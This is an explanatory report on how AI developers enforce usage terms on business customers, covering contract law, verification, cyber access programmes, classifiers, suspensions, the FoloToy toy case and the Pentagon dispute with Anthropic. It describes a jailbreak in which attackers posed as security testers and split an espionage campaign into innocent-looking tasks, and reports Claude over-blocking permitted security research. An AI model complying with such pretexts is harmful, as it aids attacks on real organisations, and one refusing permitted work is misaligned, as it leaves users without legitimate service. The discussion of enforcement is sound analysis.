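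Developers do not always sue, even when they allege large-scale violations. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Says DeepSeek, MiniMax Distilled AI Models for Gains* (2026) reports that in February 2026 Anthropic accused the Chinese developers DeepSeek, MiniMax and Moonshot of using thousands of fraudulent accounts to generate more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. Anthropic does not appear to have sued them. To succeed in court, it would have to reach companies in China and overcome the preemption argument, although it might also claim that they took trade secrets.

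As of December 2026, no US court appears to have entered judgment against a business deployer for breaking a developer's safety terms. Even the security firm's case, the easiest of the three for a developer to win, would be new.

### English and EU law

A developer has a better chance in Europe of enforcing its terms as contracts. In *Ryanair v PR Aviation* (2015), a price-comparison company copied flight data from Ryanair's website after accepting terms that prohibited it. The EU's Court of Justice held that EU database law does not stop the owner of an unprotected database from restricting its use by contract. This is almost the reverse of the American decision against Genius. The ruling still carries weight in England because it predates Brexit, and England has no general doctrine of copyright preemption.

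English courts also generally bind people who sign a contract or click to accept it. In *Parker-Grennan v Camelot* (2024), the Court of Appeal held an online lottery player to terms she had accepted by clicking. Unusually harsh terms need clearer notice. If the firm had promised not to run unapproved attacks, an English court would normally be willing to grant an injunction to stop it from breaking that promise. English courts also allow fixed payments for a breach if they protect a legitimate interest and are not out of all proportion to it. Such payments would suit a safety rule whose breach causes the developer little loss.

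English copyright law may be more generous to developers as well. Since 1988 it has protected some computer-generated works that have no human author, and it treats the person who made the necessary arrangements as the author. The government has consulted on abolishing this protection. It is unclear whether the protection covers model weights, or whether a developer would count as the author of a model's output, since the user might be the person who made the arrangements.

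Consumers have more protection than businesses. An unfair standard term does not bind a consumer in the EU or the UK. AIAL argues that the chatbot terms it studied may be unfair under EU law, but it excluded business accounts, so its argument does not help the security firm. A freelancer using the model for work would not normally count as a consumer either. In some countries, including Germany, courts can also review standard terms between businesses for fairness.

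The terms do not bind anyone who is not a party to the contract. Computer-misuse law gives a developer little further help. The UK's Computer Misuse Act creates criminal offences but no right to sue, and the EU's 2013 directive on cyberattacks states that a breach of terms of service should not be the sole basis for a prosecution.

### Statutes or termination?

Henderson and Lemley have mixed feelings about their conclusion because unenforceable terms leave developers with fewer ways to stop misuse, but enforcing the terms would let companies create legal duties by posting them online. Midjourney once threatened in its terms to "come find" users who knowingly infringed copyright and cost the company money. Researchers were testing at the time whether its image generator reproduced protected work, and Midjourney removed the threat after they complained that it discouraged research.

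Henderson and Lemley would prefer legislatures to decide which uses of AI are harmful and prohibit them by statute. A statute would bind people who never accepted a developer's terms as well as its customers, and a public authority could enforce it without proving that anyone had accepted them. They warn policymakers not to rely on developers' promises of private enforcement until a court has tested one. The warning also applies to regulators if governments require approval of model licences before release, an option a US agency mentioned in a 2024 report. A regulator that checked only the wording could approve a licence that no court would enforce.

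A developer can terminate an account without going to court, and Henderson and Lemley accept that it can generally refuse access to its own service. The developer can do this even if a court finds that the user never agreed to the terms, because that user has no contractual right to the service either. Doubts about copyright and preemption therefore matter less when a model runs only on the developer's servers.

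But a customer with a signed agreement has a right to the service, so it can challenge a termination. In 2025 the legal-data company Fastcase accused its customer Alexi of training AI models on case-law data in breach of their licence. LawNext's *Fastcase Files Lawsuit Against Alexi Over Alleged Data Misuse and Trademark Infringement* (2025) reports Alexi's reply that it was paying nearly $250,000 a year for exactly that use. Fastcase waited 30 days for Alexi to correct the alleged breach, then ended the agreement and sued. The law firm Proskauer reports that Alexi asked the court to preserve its access while the case continued. Fastcase supplied data, not a model, but the security firm could make the same request. A developer that wants to act quickly needs a contract that clearly allows suspension before anyone has proved a breach.

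California has backed termination with a statute. Its AI Transparency Act makes developers require their licensees, by contract, to keep the system able to add hidden markers that help people trace AI-generated content. A developer that learns a licensee has removed this capability must revoke the licence within 96 hours, and the licensee must then stop using the system. The statute itself imposes the licensee's duty to stop, so that duty does not depend on whether a court would enforce the contract.

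## How do developers detect and stop customers who break the terms?

Closing an account is a developer's fastest remedy, but the developer first has to find out that a customer is breaking the terms. Developers check who their customers are, keep the riskiest functions for those who pass further checks, and screen requests for signs of misuse. When they find some, they try to work out which of the customer's end users is responsible. They then send a warning, and if the misuse continues they cut off the end user or the whole customer. Weak identity checks at the start make the later steps less useful, because a developer that doesn't know who its customers are can't recognise one it has already banned.

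### Checking who the customer is

Most customers can start using a developer's API without proving who they are. The US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested this by signing up with five developers and published the results in March 2026. Landymore reports in *Children’s Toys Are Shipping With Adult AI Inside Them* that OpenAI, Google, Meta and xAI asked for little more than an email address and a credit card number. Only Anthropic asked what the testers planned to build and whether it was for minors. The testers then built a chatbot that imitated an AI teddy bear on three of the platforms, each time in under 15 minutes. The test didn't cover any checks developers make later, once a customer's traffic grows.

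Developers check customers more carefully before giving them access to some newer models and features. Singh (2025) reported that when OpenAI announced identity checks for organisations in April 2025, one government ID could verify one organisation every 90 days. Under OpenAI's *API Organization Verification*, a person can now verify only one account or organisation, and may have to take a selfie to match the ID. A business may have to supply its legal name, address, registration number and intended use of the service, which OpenAI can compare with official records.

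With these checks, OpenAI would know that the hypothetical security firm exists and that a real person applied on its behalf. The checks would also make it harder for the firm to return after a ban, but they would give OpenAI no information about the firm's clients.

### Special access for security and biology

By default, Anthropic blocks a good deal of legitimate security work because attackers do the same things. Customers can apply to have some of the blocks lifted. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, updated in October 2026, sets out three tiers:

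- **Defense Access** covers work such as analysing malware and confirming that a reported flaw is real.
- **Red Team Access** covers penetration testing, which means attacking a system with its owner's permission to find its weaknesses.
- **Specialized Access** covers tests of systems such as power grids and interbank payments. Anthropic reviews these applications together with the US government, so officials still have some influence over who gets the least restricted models.

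The security firm needs Red Team Access. If it is small and has no industry accreditation, it must have been in business for at least a year and employ at least two testers with recognised certificates. It must also provide a redacted contract, test report or client reference from the past 12 months. It must attest that it runs background checks. It can give access to no more than 75 people, and Anthropic can enforce that limit automatically by counting accounts. If the firm exceeds the limit, all its workspaces lose the special access until it is back under.

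Anthropic asks in-house and government teams to confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. It doesn't list this requirement for commercial testing firms, although they are the ones that attack other people's systems. Unauthorised testing still breaks Anthropic's usage policy, but the application mostly checks whether a firm is reputable, so a reputable firm with a dishonest client could pass.

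Approval covers only work on the firm's own systems. The firm needs a further approval for each service or product it provides to clients. Anthropic accepts applications for "managed services", in which the firm's staff operate Claude and clients receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. For Defense Access only, it also accepts some products that clients use themselves, provided the clients can't direct the model or see its raw output. It doesn't yet accept products that let clients prompt the model.

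The security firm therefore couldn't sell a penetration-testing agent for its clients to run, but it could run the agent itself and have its staff check each report. This is a much clearer requirement than a contract term asking for human review "as appropriate", and Anthropic can refuse access to a firm that won't accept it. However, the rule doesn't require anyone to approve an attack before the agent carries it out.

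OpenAI runs a similar programme called Daybreak. Its Blue tier makes some models refuse less often when a verified customer asks for help with defensive work, and its Red tier adds specialised cyber models and permits penetration testing. OpenAI lets approved customers test systems they don't own if they have explicit authorisation, but it doesn't let them resell Daybreak or build it into a product for clients. It has a separate partner programme for that.

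OpenAI also has a special access programme for life-science researchers who need a less restricted service for their work. Customers approved for Anthropic's cyber programme are still subject to the company's biology safeguards.

### Why an honest test looks like an attack

Classifiers do most of the monitoring, because no developer could employ enough people to read all its traffic. OpenAI's *Safety checks* describes a system that sorts requests to GPT-5 and later models by risk. If a request looks suspicious, OpenAI may hold back the answer while it runs more checks, and send nothing if the request fails them. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when some customers sent suspicious security requests to GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, OpenAI switched them to the older, weaker GPT-5.2.

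A classifier, like a human reviewer, would struggle to tell the security firm from a criminal, because both use agents to probe servers and write attack code. OpenAI's cyber abuse policy prohibits this work if the customer has malicious intent or lacks "proper authorization", but the code doesn't reveal intent or authorization. The firm could add a permission letter from the servers' owner to its prompt, but a criminal could forge one.

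*Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign*, published by Anthropic in November 2025, describes an operation against about 30 organisations that the company attributed to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The attackers told Claude that they worked for a legitimate security company and were carrying out defensive tests. They also divided the operation into small tasks that looked innocent on their own. Anthropic detected the campaign and banned the accounts, but only after the attackers had broken into a few of their targets.

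Even an accurate classifier will flag many honest customers if attackers are rare. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a developer screens 100,000 security sessions, of which 100 belong to attackers. The classifier flags 90% of the attackers' sessions and 1% of the honest ones. That makes 90 correct flags and 999 false ones, so about 92% of the flags are wrong. Suspending everyone flagged would cut off about eleven honest customers for each attacker.

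A developer can reduce these errors by waiting for several flags before it acts. This works well for a florist whose question about pesticides happened to look suspicious, because the florist probably won't be flagged again. It helps the security firm much less, because the firm's honest work will set off the classifier every day for the same reason. The developer can learn to expect this only from information outside the traffic, such as Anthropic's review of the firm.

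### Tracing a request to one end user

When a deployer has thousands of end users, the developer sees all their requests arrive from one account. If one user misuses the model, the developer needs a way to distinguish that user from the others.

OpenAI asks deployers to label each request with a "safety identifier", a string of characters that stays the same for each end user. OpenAI's *Safety best practices* tells deployers to hash the username or email address, which means scrambling it with a mathematical function that is hard to reverse. OpenAI can then recognise requests from the same person without learning who they are. If it is highly confident that the person has broken its policies, it can block that identifier without blocking the deployer's other users.

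This works only if the deployer cooperates. OpenAI recommends identifiers but doesn't require them. A deployer could also give all its users the same identifier, or let a blocked user sign up again and get a new one. OpenAI tells deployers to prevent blocked users from returning, but it can do little to check who is behind each identifier. Deployers have good reason to cooperate, because without identifiers OpenAI may have to cut off their whole business.

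For the security firm, an identifier for each client would be more useful than one for each employee. If one client kept asking for attacks on systems it didn't own, OpenAI could block that client and let the firm continue testing for the others. OpenAI still couldn't determine from the identifier whether the client owned the systems.

### Warning and suspension

OpenAI says that, for GPT-5 and later models, it returns an error and sends a warning email if an organisation's requests repeatedly reach a high level of risk. If such requests continue past a deadline, usually seven days, it stops the organisation's access to the model. In its current documentation, blocks on individual identifiers apply to suspicious activity in biology and chemistry.

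Seven days may be too short for an honest deployer to fix a problem. In *API Policy Violation Warning*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, the owner of an app with thousands of users described receiving a warning. The app didn't screen every input because this would have slowed it down. The owner thought finding the problem and releasing a fix might take more than 14 days, and feared losing their fine-tuned models. This is one unverified account, but the difficulty is ordinary for a small software company.

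The same seven days would be far too long for a customer whose agent is attacking hospitals. A developer needs to be able to suspend such a customer immediately, and both Anthropic's and OpenAI's terms allow this. Whether the developer does so may also depend on how much the customer pays and how many people rely on the customer's product.

### How much misuse gets through?

OpenAI's GPT Store offers some of the best evidence. The store lists chatbots that customers have made by giving ChatGPT their own instructions, files and connections to other services. OpenAI runs these chatbots and can read their instructions, so it can see much more of them than of products that use its API.

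In *Towards Safer Chatbots*, Rodriguez, Seymour, Del Alamo and colleagues (2025) tested 782 chatbots in three categories: romance, cybersecurity and academic work. They used one AI model to write prompts meant to make each chatbot break OpenAI's policies, and another to judge the answers. On a sample, the second model's judgments closely matched those of human reviewers. They found signs of non-compliance in 58.7% of the chatbots.

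The study used prompts designed to provoke violations, and it traced most of the failures to OpenAI's underlying model, not to the customers' changes. That figure therefore doesn't mean that most of the customers were misbehaving, and suspending them would not have fixed much.

In *GPTracker*, Shen, Shen, Backes and colleagues (2025) looked instead for chatbots built for a prohibited purpose. They collected more than 750,000 chatbots from the store over eight months and, using an AI scoring system and human review, identified about 2,000 such cases, or less than 0.3%. This is probably an undercount, because some makers disguised what their chatbots did. Still, the two studies together suggest that deliberate abuse is rare and that ordinary products often fail under pressure. A deployer whose only fault was trusting the model may need a warning and a technical fix more than a ban.

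Developers publish some enforcement figures. In October 2025, OpenAI reported that since February 2024 it had disrupted more than 40 networks that broke its policies. Anthropic regularly publishes how many accounts it has banned and how many appeals succeeded. These figures show that developers enforce their terms, but not what share of violations they catch. They also cover ordinary chatbot users, so they show little about how often a developer suspends a business that builds on its models.

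Klyman found in 2024 that developers rarely explained how they enforced their policies. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, by Wan, Klyman, Kapoor and colleagues, scores developers out of 100 on what they disclose more generally. The average fell from 58 in 2024 to about 40 in 2025, and developers were especially secretive about how people use their models after release. Only a few of the index's questions concern enforcement, though, so the score is a rough guide to how much developers disclose about it.

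### The teddy bear that lost its model

FoloToy, a Singapore company, sold an AI teddy bear called Kumma for $99. The bear used OpenAI's GPT-4o by default, but buyers could choose other models. The PIRG Education Fund tested the bear for its annual report on dangerous toys, published in November 2025.

Landymore's *OpenAI Restores GPT Access for Teddy Bear That Recommended Pills and Knives* reports that the GPT-4o version of the teddy bear explained sexual fetishes in detail and once asked the user which would be the most fun to explore. When the testers switched to a model from the French developer Mistral, the bear told them where to find knives and pills and how to light matches.

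OpenAI suspended FoloToy within days of the report. It told OPB that FoloToy had violated its policies, which forbid using its services to endanger or sexualise children (*Ahead of the holidays, consumer and child advocacy groups warn*, 2025). OpenAI has said it uses classifiers to help protect minors, but it took action publicly only after a consumer group bought the toy and talked to it.

FoloToy's chief executive, Larry Wang, told CNN on 19 November that the company had withdrawn its AI products and was carrying out a safety audit (Bacon, 2025, *AI-powered children's toys are here, but are they safe?*). The audit took about a week, and Kumma was back on sale by the end of the month.

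It is unclear whether FoloToy regained access to OpenAI's models. FoloToy said on its website that the bear now used a chatbot from Coze, a platform owned by the Chinese company ByteDance, according to eNCA's *Singapore AI teddy back on sale after recall over sex chat scare*. But the page where customers chose a model listed two versions of OpenAI's new GPT-5.1. Landymore took this as a sign that OpenAI had ended the suspension, but neither company would confirm it.

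In March 2026, OpenAI told PIRG that FoloToy's access was still revoked, but FoloToy was still advertising GPT-5.1. FoloToy may have been advertising a model it no longer had, or it may have regained access through another account or a reseller. OpenAI didn't explain the discrepancy, so nobody outside the two companies can tell whether the ban held.

PIRG tested the bear again in December 2025 and found that it no longer taught children to light matches or discussed fetishes, according to *Chatbot-powered toys rebuked for discussing sexual, dangerous topics with kids*. The suspension probably contributed to this improvement, but FoloToy was also facing bad publicity around the world just before Christmas.

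A developer may not know that its model is in a toy. The Chinese company Alilo marketed an AI bunny as using OpenAI's technology, and PIRG found that the bunny discussed sexual topics in detail. OpenAI said it could see no API activity from Alilo's domain. Google prohibits using its models in products for minors, but PIRG found at least five toys whose makers claimed to use them.

Tests a year later found similar faults. Two of the seven AI toys PIRG tested in 2026 gave sexually explicit information, according to National Law Review's *AI Toys Face Growing Scrutiny Over Child Safety*. Common Dreams' *AI Toys Talking to Kids About Bondage and Weapons* reports that Amazon now requires sellers to get AI toys approved before listing them, and that New York and California have enacted temporary bans.

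### Customers that are hard to see or easy to lose

Some business customers have "zero data retention", which means the developer doesn't store their prompts or the model's answers. Customers often have good reasons for this, such as a duty to keep their clients' information secret. A classifier can still block a dangerous request as it arrives, but if a victim complains a month later, the developer has no record to examine. The developer also can't search several weeks of requests for an attack that someone has split into small steps.

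Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore tied their cyber programmes to data retention, with exceptions. Anthropic requires retention for everyone in its programme, though some exempt organisations may do internal work without it. OpenAI's *Enterprise Daybreak onboarding* states that API projects with zero data retention generally need an additional system called Private Safety Processing.

Resellers cause a similar problem. Anthropic's programme normally requires that a person can review the classifiers' flags, and Anthropic says Amazon's Bedrock doesn't yet support this. For now, Anthropic admits customers on Bedrock only if they have a data-retention exemption, which covers internal work. The security firm buys Claude through Bedrock, so it seems unable to use the programme for its clients.

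NopSec, a security company, has claimed that the programme lets its Claude-based platform on Bedrock avoid the default blocks. Anthropic has since changed the rules. OpenAI does offer both Daybreak tiers through Bedrock.

Some intermediaries can help a developer trace misuse. Vercel's *AI Gateway Safety Identifiers* describes a service that passes each end user's identifier to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. But an attacker who uses several resellers leaves only part of the evidence with each, so every company involved may see too little to become suspicious.

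People who expect a ban can also use false identities. The Chinese developers that Anthropic accused of copying Claude's abilities allegedly used thousands of fraudulent accounts. A rule of one verification per person makes this harder, but a banned company can set up a new business or ask someone else to apply. The model's developer can look for links between old and new accounts, such as shared payment details, though unrelated customers may also share these.

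A banned customer may be able to switch to another developer's model instead of returning. FoloToy already offered its customers a choice of models, and it had a replacement for OpenAI's within about two weeks. Without a shared register of banned customers, the next developer may not know about the ban.

### When the developer stops the wrong customer

In April 2026, security researchers complained that Claude was blocking them in the middle of their work. PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that once Claude had flagged part of a conversation as a violation, it could reject even a simple follow-up message, so the researchers had to restart the session. Anthropic acknowledges that its safeguards still block some permitted work, even for approved customers.

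Customers who want to challenge a decision have few options. OpenAI says that nobody can manually override its verification results and that it can't give further details about a decision. Some customers may get a second attempt or an appeal, but OpenAI doesn't promise either to all customers. It also can't currently unblock an end user's identifier after blocking it. Anthropic lets rejected applicants to its cyber programme reapply after seven days, but reserves the right to withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees activity that breaks its policies.

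Some customers have complained on OpenAI's forum about being refused access or losing it. In *ID Verified, Then Locked Out by OpenAI*, a user claims to have passed the identity check and then been refused without a reason or another chance. In *Daybreak Blue/TAC access lost due to confirmed technical issue* (2026), another describes losing approved access in August and then being told they might be ineligible. Nobody has verified these stories, and people who had no trouble rarely post about it, so the complaints can't show how common these problems are.

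The consequences are worse for a deployer than for an individual, because the deployer's clients lose the service too. A fair procedure would tell the security firm which requests caused the problem and let it show the owner's permission to a person who could reverse the decision. Developers have some reason to keep their explanations vague, since attackers could learn from a detailed one what to avoid, but this doesn't justify refusing to look at new evidence.

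Banks detect money laundering by establishing what is normal for each customer and looking for departures from it, Helton notes in *I’m Sorry Dave, This Request Triggered Restrictions On Violative Cyber Content*. A developer that did the same would expect attack code from a penetration-testing firm but find it suspicious from a bakery. Anthropic's tiers are a step in this direction, but sorting customers into three groups is much cruder than knowing what each one normally does.

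Strict enforcement can also stop the people who find the faults. PIRG discovered what was wrong with Kumma by asking a children's toy about sex and drugs, and a classifier might have mistaken its testers for abusers. Klyman warns that scrupulous enforcement can keep researchers out. Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026), in *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, drew on workshops and consultations with 39 experts, and found that developers restrict outside evaluators' access because they fear theft and misuse. The evaluators then lack the information they need to test the models properly. (Google supported the project.)

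*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor, Klyman and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue or suspend researchers who test their models in good faith. Attackers would claim to be researchers, just as the hackers in Anthropic's report claimed to be security testers, so the paper suggests letting trusted outsiders, such as universities, vouch for researchers in advance, or having independent reviewers hear their appeals. The security firm would benefit from the same arrangement, especially if the reviewer could read its clients' permission letters without passing them to a developer that sells a competing product.

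## What happens when the customer is stronger than the developer?

The power to cut off a customer gives a developer less leverage when the customer can buy elsewhere or punish the developer for refusing. Anthropic faced such a customer in 2026, when it tried to keep two restrictions on the US military's use of Claude.

### The two restrictions

The Department of Defense, which now calls itself the Department of War, has used a version of Claude for national-security work since March 2025. It got the model through the platforms of other companies, which had agreed to a usage policy that Anthropic wrote for defence. This policy was looser than the commercial one and allowed foreign intelligence analysis and offensive cyber operations. It prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons attack without a person making the decision.

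Anthropic had no technical way to enforce the policy. It could not see the department's prompts, and it could not alter or shut down a model already running on the department's systems, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic had to rely on the department and its suppliers to keep their word.

In autumn 2025, the department wanted to add Claude to its internal platform, GenAI.mil. It told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and let the department, its contractors and its subcontractors use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept these two. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth extended the demand to other developers by ordering that all the department's contracts for AI services include an "any lawful use" provision.

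Hegseth met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on 24 February. He said the department had many other vendors who had never raised such concerns, and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses of Claude. If it refused, he would declare it a supply chain risk, a label the government normally reserves for companies tied to foreign adversaries. Alternatively, he might treat Claude as essential and invoke the Defense Production Act to compel Anthropic to supply it without restrictions.

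Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next afternoon, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave departments like Defense six months to phase it out. About an hour later, Hegseth announced that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity" with Anthropic. Taken literally, his announcement would have stopped a company that sells boots to the army from using Claude for its payroll.

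Hegseth signed the formal designation on 3 March. The next morning Emil Michael, the under secretary negotiating with Amodei, emailed him about the latest draft contract and wrote, "I think we are very close here."

### Two laws and two rulings

Hegseth had relied on two procurement laws, and Anthropic challenged them in separate courts.

The first law, section 3252 of title 10 of the US Code, covers the risk that an "adversary" may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national-security system. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California set aside the designation made under this law. She held that the law targets covert acts such as planting malicious code, not openly insisting on a contract term. Hegseth had also skipped required steps. The risk assessment should have come from the under secretary for intelligence, but Michael wrote it while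 negotiating the contract. The government conceded that no statute supported the ban on all commercial activity.

Lin also found that the government had unconstitutionally punished Anthropic for criticising it. Michael had complained in a memo of the company's "increasingly hostile manner through the press", and the government admitted that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect.

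The second law, section 4713 of title 41, is broader, covering the risk that "any person" may sabotage a product or "otherwise manipulate" its design or operation. On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, upheld the designation under this law by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas reasoned that Anthropic manipulates Claude by training it to refuse certain tasks. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends on what a supplier does, not why.

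The majority also rejected the retaliation claim. The judges said the department had put up with Anthropic's advocacy for years and ended the relationship because Anthropic refused a contract term. The ultimatum supports this reading, since Hegseth threatened the designation to obtain that term. But Michael's memo lists the company's press statements among the reasons for the designation, so it is hard to believe the statements played no part.

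In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson argued that "manipulate" should cover only deceptive or subversive acts, like the sabotage listed beside it. Otherwise the government could blacklist any contractor that honestly enforced a restriction it disliked. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* warns that the court's reasoning could extend to a software company that can cut off a customer for not paying. If so, a developer's fastest remedy against a customer that breaks its terms could become a reason to exclude the developer from government work.

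On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The government replied in November that the case raises no legal questions of broad significance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse expects the full court to take the case because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 2026). The court had not announced a decision by late November.

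As of December 2026, the section 4713 designation remains in force. The department can remove Claude from its systems and forbid contractors to use it in defence work. The appeals court's ruling does not bar other agencies from buying Claude, and contractors can still use it for unrelated business.

### Who should decide what the military may do?

The government argues that decisions about the use of force belong to an elected president and the officials who answer to him. It says Congress and the courts already set limits, and that a company adding its own is making policy without having been elected. A practical objection is that commanders need to know in advance whether a tool will work. Michael claimed that Anthropic had offered to consider exceptions if the department called it in real time, which would work poorly during a missile attack. Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal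 Court’s Ruling*, writes that Lin gave too little weight to the uncertainty created when a supplier of critical technology "reserves control over lawful military uses".

Anthropic accepted that the department makes military decisions and presented its restrictions as limits on what the product could safely do. It considered Claude too unreliable to control lethal weapons without a person, and it believed surveillance law did not account for a system that can assemble scattered information about millions of people. Amodei repeatedly offered to help the department switch suppliers if it found the terms unacceptable.

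The reliability argument is stronger for weapons than for surveillance. A manufacturer knows about faults in its product that the buyer may not, and it would be normal for an engine maker to refuse to certify an engine for a use it considered unsafe. An objection to mass surveillance also concerns what a government should be allowed to know about its citizens. Congress is a better place to settle that question than a sales contract, but until Congress acts, an "all lawful uses" clause settles it in the government's favour.

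Both sides agreed that the department could have bought from someone else. The department's best reason for going further was that Claude might still reach it indirectly, inside a contractor's product. Lin replied that ordinary procurement rules seem able to deal with risky subcontractors. The appeals court, however, accepted the department's wish for a "clean break" instead of a slow review of each system.

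The department has also come to describe the restrictions more broadly. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Michael as saying in November that Anthropic's terms forbid battlefield management and weapons development. The court record describes a much narrower dispute, in which Anthropic had agreed to drop everything except the two restrictions. Michael may have been referring to the ordinary commercial terms.

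Anthropic could afford to refuse. It told the appeals court that cancelled contracts might cost it hundreds of millions or billions of dollars, but it went public in November at a valuation well over $1 trillion. A smaller developer that depended on defence contracts would probably have signed.

### What OpenAI agreed to

OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours of Hegseth's post. It accepted use for all lawful purposes, but said it would run the models from its own cloud, keep control of its safeguards and have security-cleared staff involved. Contract extracts published by OpenAI bar the department from letting the models independently direct autonomous weapons where law or department policy requires human control. After criticism, OpenAI said the two sides had added a ban on intentional domestic surveillance of Americans.

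The weapons clause mostly repeats limits the department already had. OpenAI said its contract fixed those limits as they stood when it signed, so a later change in policy would not loosen them. If that is right, the clause adds some protection, but it still permits any autonomous weapon that the policy of early 2026 allowed. Amodei called the safeguards "safety theater" in an internal memo, though he was writing about a competitor that had just won the business his company had lost.

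Running the model itself may protect OpenAI more than the wording does, because it lets OpenAI block a request, which Anthropic could not do on the department's systems. But the September ruling makes this control legally risky. If training a model to refuse tasks counts as manipulation, a filter that blocks them could count too. OpenAI is safe as long as the department is satisfied with the arrangement.

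### Clauses that start with the customer

Flow-down clauses normally pass a developer's rules on to the end user, but government purchasing can send rules in the opposite direction. An agency puts a term in its contract with a main contractor. The contractor then needs its software supplier to accept the same term, and the supplier needs the developer of the underlying model to accept it too. These companies don't have to sell to the government, but any that want the revenue must accept the term.

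The ban on Claude now spreads through FAR 52.204-30, a clause in the rules for federal contracts. It forbids a contractor to provide or use an excluded source's products "as part of the performance of the contract" and requires the contractor to put the same prohibition in its subcontracts. If the hypothetical security firm tests a weapons maker's network under a defence contract containing this clause, it cannot use Claude for that work, even though it has never dealt with the Pentagon.

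It is less clear whether the clause would also cover the firm using Claude to write its invoices, or using accounting software that has Claude inside it. National Law Review predicts that some contractors will remove Anthropic's products entirely because they can't tell where the ban stops. Companies across the defence industry have already received requests to certify that they don't use Claude. A supplier that wants to keep its customer may sign a broader promise than the law requires.

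Hegseth's "any lawful use" instruction is more ambitious, because it limits what developers may prohibit. The General Services Administration, which buys for much of the civilian government, proposed a similar clause for AI systems in March 2026. As drafted, it would let the government use a system for any lawful purpose and hold contractors responsible for the developers behind their products. A 2025 executive order also requires agencies to write "truth-seeking" and "ideological neutrality" into their contracts for language models. A vendor that doesn't comply can lose the contract and have to pay for its model's removal.

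The government could use the same method to make AI safer. An agency could refuse to buy security tests unless the contract requires a person to approve each attack. The security firm would then owe that duty directly to a customer with the money and staff to check. But this would protect only the government's own systems, and a firm that never sells to the government would not be bound by the clause.

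### OpenAI and Cursor

Companies can also be hard to control as customers. Cursor, a popular coding tool, lets programmers choose among models from several developers. SpaceX, which also owns the AI developer xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor's parent company on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI announced that it would stop supplying Cursor and proposed 12 November as the end date.

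*Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* objects to Cursor's new owner and does not accuse Cursor itself of breaking any rule. OpenAI says that Twitter broke a contract with it after Elon Musk bought Twitter, and that Musk admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms. The admission concerned training xAI's models on OpenAI's output. OpenAI added that it had a "new level of accountability" for its upcoming Astra model, which it would not supply to Cursor at all. Its contract let it cancel within a limited period after a change of ownership, so it did not have to prove a breach.

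Cursor's chief executive, Michael Truell, said he had trusted OpenAI to be "neutral infrastructure". He also said that OpenAI's models served only about 5% of Cursor's traffic, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI to End Cursor Access to Its AI Models*, and that the companies were trying to resolve the matter. It is unclear whether the cut-off took place on 12 November. Even if it did, it may not have changed much, because programmers could reportedly keep using OpenAI's models in Cursor with their own API accounts or through Microsoft's and Amazon's clouds.

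The safety explanation is plausible for Astra. OpenAI had slowed the model's development over its ability to carry out cyberattacks, and it had reason to doubt a customer whose owner had broken its terms before. Individual accounts would also let OpenAI see who was making each request. But the explanation fits the older models badly. OpenAI gave Cursor about eleven weeks' notice, far more than the seven days it usually gives customers whose requests look dangerous. And if Cursor's software handles the answers that programmers get through their own accounts, SpaceX might still be able to collect them.

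OpenAI also had commercial reasons. It competes with Cursor through its own coding tool, Codex, and with xAI in models. Withdrawing its models makes Cursor less attractive and denies xAI an easy source of training data. Anthropic also competes with xAI, but it kept Claude in Cursor. Engadget's *OpenAI will pull its models from Cursor due to SpaceXAI acquisition* reports that Anthropic promised more computing power for Claude there. Anthropic has acted as OpenAI did when that suited its interests. In 2025, it cut most of the direct access to Claude that Windsurf, another coding tool, had, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. One of Anthropic's founders said that it would be odd to sell Claude to OpenAI.

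OpenAI's stated reasons may still have been true, since a company can both distrust a customer and want to weaken it. An outsider can't tell from the decision which motive mattered more, and neither could a regulator that had left such decisions to developers.

### What does competition law permit?

The US Supreme Court said in *United States v. Colgate* (1919) that a company can generally choose its customers, unless it aims to create or maintain a monopoly. In *Aspen Skiing* (1985), the Court held a dominant ski company liable after it ended a profitable joint ticket with its smaller rival and refused to sell lift tickets to the rival even at full price. In *Verizon v. Trinko* (2004), the Court described *Aspen Skiing* as close to the outer limit of antitrust liability.

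Cursor would struggle to qualify for the exception. It would have to show that OpenAI had monopoly power, even though Cursor's users sent most of their requests to other companies' models. It would also have to answer OpenAI's claim that the owner had broken contracts before. A start-up whose product could run on only one model would have a better argument, but it would still need to prove that the developer dominated a market, not just that switching was expensive.

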